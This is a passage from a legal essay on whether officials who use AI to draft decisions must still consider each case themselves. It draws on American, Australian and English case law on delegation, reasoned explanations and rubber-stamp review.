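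These duties may not last in their present form. Daly (2020), in *The Vavilov Framework and the Future of Canadian Administrative Law*, welcomed the Canadian court's attempt to settle the law but warned that the coalition of judges behind it could fracture. In the United States, Pierce (2026), in *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making*, notes that the Supreme Court relied on the duty to explain a change of position in a unanimous 2025 ruling. But he thinks justices who stick closely to statutory text could make a good case for overruling *State Farm*, because the APA requires only a "concise general" statement of basis and purpose for new regulations. In 1935, in the last major ruling before Congress passed the APA, the Court upheld an agency's action because the agency's lawyer could suggest a plausible justification. Pierce hopes the justices will not return to that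 approach, which would leave little point in judging the written reasons.

### Does a person have to do the reasoning?

Two contributions to the Notice & Comment symposium on AI and the APA come close to a direct argument about this. Jones and Ünel, in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, observe that the statute does not prohibit agencies from using computers to analyse evidence or even recommend policies. Agencies already use mathematical models, and they often pay contractors to read and summarise public comments. On this view, the law requires a final rule with supporting evidence, responses to significant comments and a coherent explanation. If a rule meets those conditions on its face, a court is unlikely to examine how the agency used AI, perhaps unless something else suggests that the agency relied on it too much. A badly reasoned rule will fail whether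 or not the agency used AI.

Here Jones and Ünel are mostly predicting how judges will react, not recommending that agencies leave the work to software. They think that a judge who already distrusts an agency's explanation might rule against the agency after learning that AI helped write it. They also suggest that an agency can better defend its decision if a model lists three possible standards, with the pros and cons of each, and the agency chooses one. If the model proposes a single standard and the agency adopts it without further explanation, the agency may have failed to consider alternatives.

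Ascher and Lewis focus on what the law requires officials to do before they write their reasons. The APA allows an agency to adopt a rule only "after consideration of the relevant matter presented", and the Supreme Court requires agencies to "examine" the data. Ascher and Lewis infer that Congress expected officials to actually reason about the problem. Their main example is the DOGE plan, which allowed 12 minutes to review each AI-generated proposal. They argue that an agency that did this would have abdicated its duties to deliberate and explain, and that a court might well find its reasons contrived. At an ordinary reading speed, a reviewer could read about 3,000 words in 12 minutes but would have no time left to check them.

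Ascher and Lewis also make an argument that someone who judges an agency only by its written reasons could accept. When an agency bases a rule on a mathematical model, it must explain and defend the model's assumptions. Ascher and Lewis would extend this requirement to language models. The agency would have to explain how it chose and prompted the model, how it checked the output, and why it considers the results reliable. On this reading, an explanation that leaves out the AI is incomplete, even if it covers everything else well. They call their analysis provisional and leave open how it applies to lighter uses of AI.

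The two pairs could both be right, since officials may have a duty that courts rarely enforce. The duty to consider the evidence has been much like that since Morgan IV. The pairs would disagree about a rule with excellent reasons and clear proof that nobody had thought about it. If one of the 12-minute proposals turned out to be flawless and a leaked memo then revealed the 12 minutes, Ascher and Lewis would want the court to strike the rule down. Jones and Ünel might count the leak as the kind of outside evidence that makes a judge look further, but if the judge then found every comment answered, it is not obvious what they would find wrong with the rule. Neither pair cites a ruling on such facts. The statutory language favours Ascher and Lewis, because "after consideration" requires the agency to consider before it acts, however good its written reasons are.

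Orbea and Froude's *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI* proposes a middle position. They want judges to look harder at the use of AI when Congress has left the agency to make broad value judgements, when the AI produced drafts or analysis instead of just finding documents, and when the subject affects people's rights or safety. The woman's case would call for a hard look on the last two counts, but it might not on the first if the statute sets out fairly precisely who qualifies.

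### When good reasons cost nothing

The most serious objection to this position is that persuasive reasons now take so little effort to write. Nevada, for example, wanted to cut the time for a ruling on an unemployment benefit appeal from three hours to five minutes, according to press reports quoted by Frank Pasquale in AUSPUBLAW. A Google AI service would use the hearing transcript and documents to recommend a result, with its own analysis. A human referee would review the recommendation, and sign and issue it if they agreed. If they disagreed, they would have to revise the document, and the department would then investigate the discrepancy.

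Every claimant would get written reasons, possibly better ones than before. But a referee who spent three hours on a ruling had time to notice that a witness avoided a question or that a date did not fit. A claimant reading the new ruling could not tell whether anyone had looked for such problems. A referee who disagreed with the software would also get extra work and an investigation, which discourages referees from looking for mistakes.

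Pasquale concludes that the law should often require human reasoners as well as reasons. He would exempt simple matters with little at stake, such as an online fishing licence.

In *Ticking the Boxes*, Aida worries that officials who use a model to write their reasons may miss problems with their decisions, and the finished text cannot show whether this happened. People often discover what is wrong with their view while trying to write it down. An official who tries to rebut a good objection may find that they can't, but if a model writes even the first draft, the official may never run into the difficulty. A junior employee told to reject every objection might also develop qualms along the way, whereas a model prompted to "rebut and reject all critical comments" probably won't.

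If Aida is right, some of the value of written reasons came from the work of writing them. A court that judges only the finished letters would not notice the loss of that value, because the letters would look the same or better.

A decent reply is that officials were never that open-minded. Jones and Ünel describe agencies that mostly finish a rule before they invite comments, then write their responses to protect it in court. Aida acknowledges similar criticisms but answers that courts have a test for whether a final rule has moved too far from the proposal, which suggests that agencies sometimes change course. That is only indirect evidence, and it does not establish that drafting caused the changes. An official can also develop doubts while reading someone else's draft, though probably less often than while writing their own.

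### Copied and stock reasons

Courts had to deal with reasons written by someone other than the judge long before language models existed. American trial judges sometimes announce who has won and ask the winner's lawyers to draft the detailed findings. In *Holsey v. Armour & Co* (1982), the trial judge had adopted the winners' long draft with trivial changes, over the losing side's objections. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, said the partisan tone of such findings gives them less "weight and dignity" than a judge's independent work. LLRX's *Cut and Paste Opinions* (2015) records that the same court had condemned the practice many times.

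The U.S. Supreme Court was more tolerant in *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City, NC* (1985). A woman had sued for sex discrimination after the city turned her down for a job as recreation director. The judge ruled for her in a short memorandum, asked her lawyer to expand it, and gave the city a chance to respond. His final findings differed considerably from the lawyer's draft. The Supreme Court held that even findings a judge adopts word for word are the judge's own, and that an appeal court may reverse them only if they are clearly wrong. But it criticised judges who copy drafts wholesale, particularly drafts that state conclusions without pointing to the evidence.

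An official who decides a case, writes down why, and has a model turn the notes into a letter is in a position similar to that judge's. The official in the benefits case is in a different position, because the model proposed both the result and the reasons, the official had written nothing beforehand, and the woman had no chance to comment on the draft before it took effect.

Canada's Supreme Court considered a more extreme example in *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital* (2013). The trial judge in a medical negligence case had copied 321 of the judgment's 368 paragraphs from the plaintiffs' submissions. The Court held that copying alone does not invalidate a judgment. The losing side must show that a reasonable person would conclude the judge had failed to consider the issues and decide them independently. The losing side failed to show this, partly because the judge had rejected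 some of the plaintiffs' important arguments. An official who accepts every word of every AI draft leaves no such evidence of independence.

The nearest ruling on software comes from Canadian visa refusals. The immigration department uses a tool called Chinook, which shows applicants' details in a spreadsheet and offers officers standard wording for refusals. *Decisions made by AI* (Falco, 2025) describes *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023). An officer in Turkey had refused the applicant a work permit, doubting that he would leave Canada at the end of his stay. The applicant called Chinook a form of AI and argued that he had a right to know how the officer had used it. The Federal Court held that any use of AI was irrelevant, because an officer had made the decision and the court's job was to review whether that decision was fair and reasonable.

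This is close to what Jones and Ünel predict for American courts. But the applicant wanted to know how much of the work the software had done, and the judge answered that an officer had made the decision, which assumes part of what was in dispute. The case is also only one ruling, about a tool far simpler than a language model.

Stock wording is a problem when it does not fit the case. In *Patel v. Canada* (2020), the same court recognised that visa officers are under heavy pressure but still required them to respond to each applicant's evidence. An officer may refuse an application in three standard sentences if those sentences address that application.

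### What specific reasons still expose

According to The Regulatory Review, software that assessed disabled patients in Arkansas reduced an amputee's home care because the patient had no "foot problems". Anyone who knew the patient and saw that reason would spot the mistake. A letter saying only that the patient's assessed needs had fallen would have hidden it. Specific reasons help people catch such mistakes no matter who wrote them, and even if nobody at the agency read them.

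The woman in the benefits case could use them too. Suppose the letter says that, according to her doctor, she can walk 400 metres without help, but she has the doctor's report, which gives the figure as 40. Her lawyer can show a judge both documents, and the judge will see that the explanation runs counter to the evidence. The discrepancy would not prove that the official had skipped the report, since careful readers also misread numbers, and a correct figure would not have proved that anyone had opened it.

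Sometimes a mistake is gross enough to reveal a missing check. Pasquale mentions in AUSPUBLAW that the staff of two American federal judges used AI to draft orders that misquoted state law and attributed invented quotations to defendants. It is hard to believe that anyone compared those orders with the files. Better models will make fewer such errors, so the letters will become more accurate, but people will lose one of the few signs that nobody is checking them.

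Specific reasons are less helpful when the mistake is an omission, because the reader has to know what was left out. The woman knows what was in her own file and will notice if the letter doesn't mention her specialist, but someone who relies on a safety regulation may not know which study the agency overlooked. Reasons also expose errors only if they are read by someone with a motive to look for errors, and there may be no such reader when an AI agent explains a change to a company's software.

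Courts and legislatures could respond by asking for more detail. Agencies used to have a fair excuse for form letters, because officials had no time to write anything better. That excuse is much weaker if a model can draft a full answer in seconds, and Aida makes a similar point about the argument for trimming the APA's procedures. It would be reasonable to require an agency to cite the page behind every finding and answer each of the person's main arguments. The woman's lawyer would then find the 40 metres in a minute or two. But the model can supply the page numbers too, so the lawyer could not tell from them whether the official had ever looked at those pages.

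## Third position: look for evidence that the person considered the case

In 2019 an Australian court quashed a minister's decision to cancel a man's visa, although the man did not claim on appeal that the written reasons contained a legal error. Two of the three judges concluded that the minister had spent no more than eleven minutes on the matter and that this was too little time to think about it properly.

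People who hold the third position approve of that result. They argue that if a statute gives a decision to a particular person, that person has to think about the case, and a signature or a well-drafted letter is no substitute. Courts can infer whether the person did so from the time available, the emails sent around the time of the decision and the mistakes the official failed to notice. Sometimes these facts make it fairly clear that the official didn't really think about the case. A court can often find them without the kind of questioning that American judges have largely ruled out since Morgan IV.

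### What it means to consider a case

Australian courts have worked out this approach in some detail, mostly in disputes about ministers. The starting point is *Tickner v Chapman* (1995). Robert Tickner, the minister for Aboriginal affairs, had imposed a 25-year ban on building a bridge to Hindmarsh Island in South Australia, to protect places that mattered to Aboriginal women. The statute required him to consider a report and the representations attached to it. Some of that material came in envelopes marked for women only, so he left it to a female adviser to read. The Federal Court held on appeal that he had not considered the representations as the statute required, so the ban was invalid.

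Chief Justice Black said that considering a document involves an "active intellectual process" directed at it, and that some documents require more effort than others. Justice Burchett said that staff could tell the minister what the facts and arguments were, but that the minister could not simply accept their view of what the arguments were worth.

Burchett's distinction is useful for AI. If a system tells the official in the benefits case what the medical report contains, it is doing what Burchett allowed staff to do. If it adds that the report is too weak to support the claim, it also does the part he reserved for the minister. The official may agree with the system, but has to weigh the report first.

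In a similar dispute a year later, the court relied on timing. The representations would have taken days to read, and nothing showed that the minister had been in the office that held them until the day before he signed. An adviser testified that the minister normally read everything, but the minister himself gave no evidence, and the court inferred that he had not read the representations.

### Forty-three minutes for two cases

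The best-known example is the Federal Court of Australia's *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017). At 4:15 pm on 14 December 2016 the court set aside the immigration minister's decisions to cancel the visas of two men with alleged links to motorcycle gangs, and ordered their immediate release. The minister could keep them in detention only by cancelling the visas again. Officials emailed about 370 pages on Mr Carrascalao to the minister's office at 7:37 pm, and about 330 pages on the other man, Mr Taulahi, six minutes later. The minister cancelled Taulahi's visa at 8:18 and Carrascalao's at 8:25.

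The judges allowed five minutes for someone to print and collate the first bundle, which left the minister at most 43 minutes for both cases. If he had taken the cases one after the other, he would have had 30 minutes for Taulahi and 13 for Carrascalao. The judges thought the time was too short however he divided it. He could hardly have started early, because a senior official had told colleagues that afternoon to show him only the final versions. He had cancelled both visas once before, but that was seven or eight months earlier, and he offered no evidence of how much he remembered.

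The minister had signed the department's draft reasons without changing a word. In them, the department had repeatedly written that he had "considered", "noted" or "accepted" something. The judges said these words should mean he had actually formed each of those views, which would take a while. He may have sincerely believed he had fully considered the cases, but the judges did not think his belief settled the matter.

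A quick reader could get through the two departmental submissions and the two sets of draft reasons, about 41 pages in total, in 43 minutes. The judges expected more than that because the submissions directed the minister to the attachments, because the decisions would seriously affect the men and their families, and because neither man had a right to be heard beforehand.

The court also rejected a narrower complaint, that the minister had given only lip service to a few pages from Carrascalao's lawyer. The minister had a summary of those pages and could have read them in the time he had. So the amount of time could show that he had not considered the whole file properly, but not which parts he had skipped.

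### How a court reconstructed eleven minutes

In *Carrascalao*, the judges knew roughly when the papers arrived and when the minister signed. The case with the eleven minutes, *Chetcuti v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (Federal Court of Australia, 2019), was harder because nobody had recorded when the minister started reading.

Frederick Chetcuti had come to Australia from Malta at the age of two and had served 24 years in prison for murdering his wife. The minister cancelled his visa in March 2017, later agreed that a court should quash that decision, and planned to make a new one as soon as it did. He could not sign until the court had acted, but he was free to start reading. The papers ran to about 130 pages. The evidence about the morning of 14 August 2017 consisted mainly of emails and a computer entry:

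- At 9:16 am a liaison officer in the minister's office emailed the department that the papers were on his desk.
- At 9:30 someone noted in the document system that the papers were for him to consider while waiting for news from the department.
- At 10:14 a departmental lawyer emailed that the court had quashed the old decision and that the minister was "now able to consider the submission".
- At 10:25 the minister signed and wrote down the time.

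The minister therefore had between 11 and 69 minutes. His lawyers accepted that 11 would have been too few, so the parties disputed only when he had started. The trial judge, who had needed more than 20 minutes to read one 46-page attachment, agreed that 11 minutes was far too short. But Chetcuti had to prove that the minister had started late, and the judge was not persuaded.

On appeal, two of the three judges inferred that the minister had not started on the papers early. They could draw on the Federal Court of Australia's decision in *Burgess v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2018), in which officials had used very similar wording to tell the same office that the minister could now consider a case. The judge in *Burgess* inferred that the minister had not looked at the papers before then and had spent at most 15 minutes on them. The evidence in *Chetcuti* was more mixed,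 because the 9:30 entry suggested that at least one person expected the minister to start early, and none of the messages recorded what he did.

The minister signed a statement that he had considered all the information provided "by, or on behalf of" Chetcuti in connection with the possible cancellation. There was no such information, because nobody had told Chetcuti that a new decision was coming. This mistake contributed to the majority's conclusion, because they thought a minister who had spent long enough on the papers would probably have noticed and corrected it.

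The majority also relied on a missing witness. Under a rule from *Jones v Dunkel* (1959), if a party fails without explanation to call a witness, a court may infer that the witness would not have helped that party. The court can then draw an unfavourable conclusion with more confidence, but only if other evidence already supports it. In *Carrascalao* the judges had applied the rule because neither the minister nor his chief of staff gave evidence. In *Chetcuti* the majority found it unnecessary to decide whether the minister's own failure to give evidence counted against him, since courts usually accept that ministers are too busy to testify. They relied instead on his failure to call the liaison officer, who could probably have said whether the minister was at his desk.

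Justice O'Callaghan dissented. The minister had agreed to the court order and knew it was coming, so he had probably begun reading while he waited. O'Callaghan thought the mistake, a failure to delete some formulaic words, had no bearing on how long the minister had spent.

The dissent seems right that the majority put a lot of weight on one standard sentence. People skim boilerplate even when they read the rest of a document carefully. The reasoning about the liaison officer is harder to fault, because only the minister's side knew when he started, and a short statement from one staff member might have settled the question.

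A court would seldom need to piece together this much evidence about a person's approval of an AI action. The agency in the benefits case has a record of when the official opened the file and when they clicked to approve. If the agency had deleted that record, a judge who followed *Chetcuti* might well be more willing to draw conclusions from the remaining evidence.

### How much time is enough?

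Chetcuti won his appeal on 2 July 2019, and a different minister cancelled his visa again that afternoon. This minister had started on the papers the day before and spent about an hour on more than 160 pages. Justice Bromberg of the Federal Court of Australia upheld the second cancellation in *Chetcuti v Minister for Immigration, Citizenship, Migrant Services and Multicultural Affairs* (2020).

The minister's lawyers had argued that the only question was whether he could have considered the case properly in an hour, which is close to the test that Judge Friendly applied to the new FDA commissioner. Bromberg rejected that argument. A very short time can prove that a minister failed to consider a case, but having enough time for a cursory review does not prove that he did a proper one, so a judge has to look at the substance of what he did. The minister also missed two errors in his draft reasons,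 one of them about whether a warning in 2012 had come from an earlier minister or from the department. Bromberg thought the errors were too minor to matter.

So an unnoticed mistake counted heavily in 2019 and hardly at all in 2020. One can reconcile the two rulings, because the 2019 mistake helped establish how long the minister had spent on the case, while in 2020 everyone agreed on the time spent. Still, officials would find it hard to predict which overlooked errors a court will hold against them.

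The Federal Court of Australia's decision in *Po'oi v Minister for Immigration, Citizenship and Multicultural Affairs* (2025) went further in the government's favour. Victoria Po'oi had lived in Australia since infancy and had been convicted of kidnapping. A tribunal restored her visa, calling the case finely balanced. On a Sunday in June 2024, the minister overrode the tribunal and cancelled the visa. He certified that he had spent 1 hour and 40 minutes on the 414-page brief.

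Po'oi's lawyer argued that nobody could properly consider that much material in that time. Justice McElwaine disagreed. The statute let the minister decide what was relevant to the national interest, and he could choose which papers to read closely. A liaison officer also testified that the minister had been "meticulous" about attachments that weekend and had put another case aside until he had a transcript of an audio file. McElwaine drew no inference from the minister's silence. He warned that comparing the length of a brief with the time spent on it requires assumptions about a minister's reading ability.

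The ministers had an average of just under four seconds a page in *Carrascalao*, about five in the first *Chetcuti* case, 14 in *Po'oi* and 22 in the second *Chetcuti* case. Nobody had to read every page, so these figures cannot set a legal minimum, but they suggest that the court has intervened only when the pace was extreme. An official who approves an AI recommendation on a 50-page file in nine seconds has spent an average of less than a fifth of a second a page.

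The paperwork has also changed. In August 2017, the only thing the minister wrote down was when he signed. In July 2019, an official emailed his successor's office after the decision to ask how long it had taken, and an adviser replied that it had taken an hour. By June 2024, the signed record included the total time. It looks as though officials learned what evidence courts wanted. A total that a decision-maker certifies for the file is weaker evidence than the 2017 emails, whose senders were only trying to get papers signed. Even an accurate total doesn't show whether people who take longer make better decisions.

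### Relying on a summary

Most of these arguments about time assume that the minister had to read much of the file. The High Court of Australia's decision in *Minister for Immigration, Citizenship and Multicultural Affairs v McQueen* (2024) makes that assumption much harder to defend.

Joseph McQueen, an American citizen, had lost his visa after failing the character test and asked the minister to restore it. He sent 213 pages of material, including a handwritten request and letters from his partner and children. The minister could have left the case to an official but chose to decide it himself. He read only a 13-page summary and a 15-page draft of reasons for refusing. The lower courts ruled for McQueen, partly because a handwritten plea may make a different impression from a civil servant's summary of it.

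All seven High Court judges disagreed. A minister may rely on a summary alone if it is accurate and fully covers the essential content. Handwriting and emotional tone were not essential. But if the summary leaves out an important fact that the minister has to consider, the law treats him as having failed to consider it, even if he did not know about it. Parliament can also require a minister to read particular documents personally.

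The draft reasons stated that the minister had considered the documents McQueen submitted. The High Court said that this statement could no longer be accepted as accurate, but still upheld the decision. The first *Chetcuti* case might therefore end differently today. The minister's lawyers in that case conceded that he needed to read at least the bulk of the papers, and lawyers would be less likely to concede that after *McQueen*. The submission, the decision page and the draft reasons came to only 19 pages, which someone could conceivably read in eleven minutes.

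*Carrascalao* is also harder to apply now. The High Court kept the rule that a minister whose department asks him to look at a particular document must at least consider whether to do so. The brief in *Carrascalao* told the minister to decide after considering all the material, and the brief in *Po'oi* had similar wording. But McElwaine held in *Po'oi* that the department could not dictate how the minister used his power and had not asked him to look at any particular document. It is hard to see why the wording mattered so much less in 2025 than in 2017.

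The High Court did not mention AI in *McQueen*, so we can only infer what the ruling means for AI summaries. Its conditions concern what a summary contains, and an AI summary could meet them. An agency could therefore argue that an official who reads an accurate and complete AI summary has considered the case.

I see two good reasons to doubt that the ruling extends that far. First, the judges relied on the relationship between a minister and a department, whose collective knowledge the law treats as the minister's own. Someone in McQueen's case had presumably read the 213 pages in order to summarise them. If a model writes the summary and the official reads only that, no human may have read the woman's file. Second, the judges relied on the pressure of ministerial business. A caseworker whose main job is to assess files has a much weaker excuse for not opening them.

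If courts did extend the ruling to AI, the woman would also benefit, because she could attack the summary without having to prove what the official was thinking. If it gave 400 metres instead of the doctor's 40, the official would probably have failed to take an important fact into account, however carefully they read the summary. She might also cite a warning from *Carrascalao*, which the High Court repeated, that a summary may not be suitable for an argument that loses its force when shortened. A summary recording only that she "disputes the assessment" would leave out her argument that she was seen on a good day.

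### Is an unchecked computer-generated letter a decision?

In the examples so far, the requirement that someone think about the case has helped people challenging the government, but in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) it helped the government.

Mr Pintarich owed income tax and interest, and asked the tax office to waive the interest. An officer discussed payment with him and then typed details into software that produced a standard letter. The letter offered to accept $839,115.43 as a "payout figure" that included interest. Pintarich borrowed the money from a bank, which had seen the letter, and paid on time. A few months later the tax office demanded another $344,604.90 in interest. The officer gave evidence that he had never decided whether to waive the interest, because he thought he lacked the authority, and that he had not checked the letter before it went out.

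AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains that the two-judge majority in the Federal Court of Australia required a valid decision to have both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The majority accepted that the natural reading of the letter favoured Pintarich. But nobody had reached a conclusion about the interest, so there had been no decision to waive it.

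Justice Kerr dissented. He compared the letter to one that an officer dictates, gets back with an error in it, and signs without checking. He argued that an agency should not be able to disown such a letter because of what its officer privately meant. He also thought the majority's idea of a decision was becoming outdated, because automated systems increasingly decide things without any human thought. He doubted the majority's expectation that such mix-ups would be rare. The High Court refused to hear an appeal in October 2018 (The Tax Institute, 2018). The Tax Institute's commentator complained that the legal niceties were no practical help in running a modern tax system.

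This case is awkward for the third position. In the visa cases the government asked judges to trust what a minister had signed, but here it asked them to look behind its own letter. It won because its officer had not thought about the interest or checked the text. Someone who receives an AI-drafted letter promising that their payments will continue could lose in the same way. The woman whose payments stopped might use the same argument against the government and claim that nobody decided to stop them, but she would need evidence that the official had reached no conclusion, and the official is unlikely to volunteer it. Her argument would be even weaker under a statute that treats a computer's decisions as an official's own, as Australian social security law can.

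Kerr's approach seems better suited to AI-drafted letters. If an authorised official sends a letter that looks like a decision, the law should treat it as one. The recipient could then rely on it, or challenge it on the ground that nobody considered the case. The agency would bear the consequences of not checking its letters, because it is in the best position to check them.

### Dictation and fettered discretion

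English courts have two older rules that cover some of the same behaviour. One, the rule against dictation, forbids an official who has the power to decide from letting someone else decide instead. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), the housing minister refused permission to dig for gravel on farmland because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the refusal because he had in effect handed the decision to his colleague.

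The rule against fettering discretion forbids officials to follow a policy so rigidly that they stop considering individual cases. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), officials had a policy of refusing investment grants for items costing less than £25. The company had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The House of Lords held that officials could follow the policy if they were willing to listen to anyone with something new to say, and it ruled against the company because they had listened.

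These rules are related to the Australian test. The judges in *Carrascalao* traced the phrase "proper, genuine and realistic consideration" to a 1987 judgment, which also required officials to be ready to depart from a policy in a proper case.

In *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (2023), Tatiana Kazim and Joe Tomlinson apply principles of this kind to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. An official who always defers to the software may have let it make the decision, much as the housing minister let his colleague decide. An official who treats its recommendation as final, even if no written policy requires this, has stopped listening to the individual.

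This approach does not depend on how long an official spent on one file. A challenger could point to office rules, such as Nevada's plan to investigate every referee who disagreed with the software. But automation bias usually isn't written down, as the housing minister's policy was. Officials who suffer from it may believe they would overrule the system if it were wrong. A caseworker who has accepted five thousand recommendations in a row looks suspicious, but a careful caseworker with very good software would have much the same record.

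### Does the test let judges second-guess the decision?

Judges worry that this test will lead them to make decisions that belong to someone else. A judge who thinks a decision is harsh may easily conclude that the minister cannot have given the case "genuine" consideration. The High Court warned of this in 2010, and judges have repeated the warning in nearly every case since. In *Carrascalao*, the judges stressed that they were ruling only on how the minister had decided, not on whether he should have cancelled the visas. In *Failure to Give Proper, Genuine and Realistic Consideration to the Merits*, Donnelly (2018) criticises that judgment but agrees that the court showed the minister had failed to engage with the cases as a whole.

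Chetcuti's case supports the judges' view that they were not deciding whether he should stay. The court quashed the cancellation, but a minister was still free to reach the same result, and did so within hours.

The worry is more justified when a court has to decide how much thought a case deserved. The *Carrascalao* judges considered how serious the consequences were for the two men. Under *McQueen*, a court may have to decide whether something missing from a summary mattered. A judge can hardly do either without forming some view of the case itself, and a judge who sympathises with the person may set a higher standard.

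A court can mostly avoid this by requiring very little, such as enough time to read the summary and the reasons the official adopted. That minimum would catch the nine-second approval. But an official who kept the woman's file open for four minutes would probably pass, whether or not they weighed her medical evidence.

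## When courts have found review of large caseloads to be pro forma

The Australian judges could reconstruct how a minister spent a morning because only one or two decisions were in dispute. People who review AI output will usually handle the same kind of case hundreds or thousands of times, and no court could reconstruct every approval. But a long run of similar decisions may show a pattern that isn't visible in a single file. American courts have examined such patterns at a labour agency, in prisons and at law firms that sue debtors in bulk. In several cases they concluded, or thought a jury could conclude, that the review was pro forma.

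### Votes cast by assistants

The National Labor Relations Board oversees union elections in the United States. In the 1972 fiscal year, its regional directors decided 2,228 disputes about who should represent workers, and the Board itself decided 176. A losing employer could ask the Board to review a regional director's decision. These requests usually went to a panel of one Board member and two lawyers from the staffs of absent members.

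One employer challenged this practice in *KFC National Management Corp. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1974), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. The company had complained that supervisors improperly helped the union win an election, and the regional director rejected the complaint without a hearing. The company asked the Board for review and about two weeks later received a telegram refusing it "By direction of the Board". When the company asked who had voted, the Board cited Morgan IV and answered that the company had "neither right nor privilege to inquire".

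The company asked the court for the Board's memos, agendas and case summaries. The court refused, but it ordered the Board to file a statement showing the extent and date of each member's participation. Judge Friendly, who would not let anyone question the new FDA commissioner, was among the judges who issued the order. The order was consistent with Morgan IV because it required the Board to disclose whether and when members had taken part, but not their reasoning.

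The Board replied that one member had attended, and that assistants with authority to vote had represented the other two. It then conceded that this authority was general. Members seldom discussed individual cases with their assistants before a vote, and nothing suggested that the members normally checked the votes afterwards. The Board considered the case routine enough for this method.

The court held that the votes were invalid because the statute required at least two members of a three-member panel to act, and only one had. Members could still use assistants for summaries, legal research and draft opinions, but these assistants "did not merely assist the members; they acted in their stead". The court distinguished a 1959 case in which members of another board had discussed the matter for two days and then told their assistants how to vote. The Board's later statement that it had authorised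 the votes did not make the decision valid, because the absent members had still not considered the request.

The court sent the company's request back to the Board for a proper decision. The ruling's wider effect is less certain. *Improper Delegation of Decision-Making Responsibility Within the NLRB*, a comment published the same year, observed that no federal appeals court had found a delegation improper since Morgan IV. It argued that the judges should have relied on the statute alone, not also on "administrative due process", which sounds like a constitutional rule. If that is right, *KFC* is of little help where the law lets an official delegate freely, as benefit laws often do.

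An official who reads an AI summary and then decides is doing what the court allowed, but one who sets software to approve every recommendation of a certain type, and never looks at the results, has given the software something very like a general proxy. The court's order would reveal the difference without much work for the agency, which would only have to state who took part in the decision and when.

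### Prisoners whose reviews always ended the same way

Two of the required reviewers were missing in *KFC*, but in the prison cases the reviewers were present and completed the forms, often for years. The parties disputed whether those reviewers were deciding anything.

American prisons can use administrative segregation to isolate prisoners who officials think would endanger others, or be in danger, in the general population. It has no fixed end and typically means 23 hours a day in a cell. The Supreme Court held in 1983 that officials must review these cases periodically, so that they cannot use safety as a pretext for isolating someone indefinitely. *Toward a Standard of Meaningful Review* (2015) criticizes the Court for not defining meaningful review or examining how prisons' stated procedures work for individual prisoners. The appeals courts have had to do both.

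The Eighth Circuit's *Williams v. Hobbs* (2011) is the clearest case because it followed a full trial. David Williams was serving life for murder in Arkansas and had killed a fellow prisoner in 1982. Another prisoner attacked Williams in 1995, and officials isolated him, supposedly for his own protection. The attacker spent 56 days in isolation, while Williams spent nearly 14 years, including three in a Utah prison.

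A committee reviewed Williams's case about every 60 days. Witnesses said the hearings usually lasted four or five minutes, although his file was very long. One warden testified that in 32 years nobody had made a practice of reading the file before a hearing, and that only he had it during the hearing. The committee usually gave its reason by ticking a pre-printed box describing Williams as a threat to "the security and good order of the institution". Sometimes it ticked a box saying that he was chronically unable to adjust to the general population. A warden admitted this was a clerical error, since Williams had not been released into the general population to see whether he could adjust.

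The committee did not always agree that Williams should stay in isolation. In 1999 it split evenly, and the warden cast the deciding vote against release. In 2004 it recommended release, but an assistant warden vetoed this without reading the file. The assistant warden told Williams he would vote to keep him in isolation for as long as he held the job, and testified that he would do so even if Williams were "the perfect model citizen". An auditor who counted disagreements among committee members would have found some, but none could have freed Williams while that assistant warden had the final say.

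The trial judge found that the wardens and assistant wardens had not given Williams meaningful reviews, and the appeals court upheld this finding. Two of the officials had treated his past as decisive, regardless of what he did afterwards. None of those held liable had explained with reasonable specificity why he was still a threat. Some suspected him of dealing drugs, which the court said could have been a valid reason to keep him isolated if they had documented it and told him. They had not, so he had no chance to respond.

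Williams had returned to the general population in 2009. The trial judge awarded him $4,846, a dollar for each day in isolation, but the appeals court found the award wrongly calculated and sent it back. Judge Loken dissented in *Williams v. Hobbs* and would have ruled for the officials. He thought later Supreme Court decisions had undermined the 1975 precedent the majority relied on.

### Three levels of approval

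New York used a more elaborate procedure. Patrick Proctor, the prisoner in the Second Circuit's *Proctor v. LeClaire* (2017), had escaped from a maximum-security prison in 1994 and then spent 22 years in isolation, the last 13 of them in administrative segregation. Every 60 days, without exception, a committee at the prison wrote a report, a second committee at headquarters made its own recommendation, and a deputy commissioner decided.

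Proctor's lawyers questioned people from all three levels. A member of the prison committee said that he had never recommended anyone for release, and that Proctor's behaviour played no role in the decision. A member of the headquarters committee did no preparation and had never disagreed with the prison committee. The deputy commissioner had never disagreed with headquarters, and someone there filled in his part of the form before he saw it. If this testimony is accurate, reviewers at the second and third levels signed the decisions but checked very little.

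Many of the reports were almost identical for a year or more at a time. Some also used Proctor's good conduct against him. One stated that his cooperation could not "mask his resistance to authority", and others dismissed his good behaviour because isolation gave him little opportunity to misbehave. When a lawyer asked a committee member to explain such remarks, the member replied, "That's a little weird, isn't it", and said he couldn't explain them.

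The court set three minimum requirements for a meaningful review:

1. Officials must actually evaluate whether isolation is justified, without having decided beforehand to continue it whatever the evidence shows.
2. They must ask whether the justification exists now or will exist in the future, and consider new evidence. They may give past events a lot of weight but may not rely on those alone.
3. They must keep to a valid purpose, such as safety, and not let isolation turn into further punishment.

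The court found enough evidence for a trial on whether Proctor's reviews had failed these requirements, but it did not find that they had. The trial apparently never took place. According to Solitary Watch's *Indefinite Solitary Confinement in New York's Prisons* (2019), the prison department agreed to settle in January 2019. Another prisoner in isolation told Solitary Watch that officials settled such cases to avoid changing the system.

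The first two requirements would suit many AI-assisted decisions. Suppose the benefits agency reviews the woman's case every six months, and the AI system starts each recommendation from the previous one. If an official approves the recommendations without looking at her latest medical report, the agency will have a complete set of reviews that all depend on old evidence.

### What Tyrone Walker could prove without admissions

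Proctor's lawyers could question officials under oath. Tyrone Walker represented himself and could not afford to do this, so his case is a better test of what the paperwork alone can prove.

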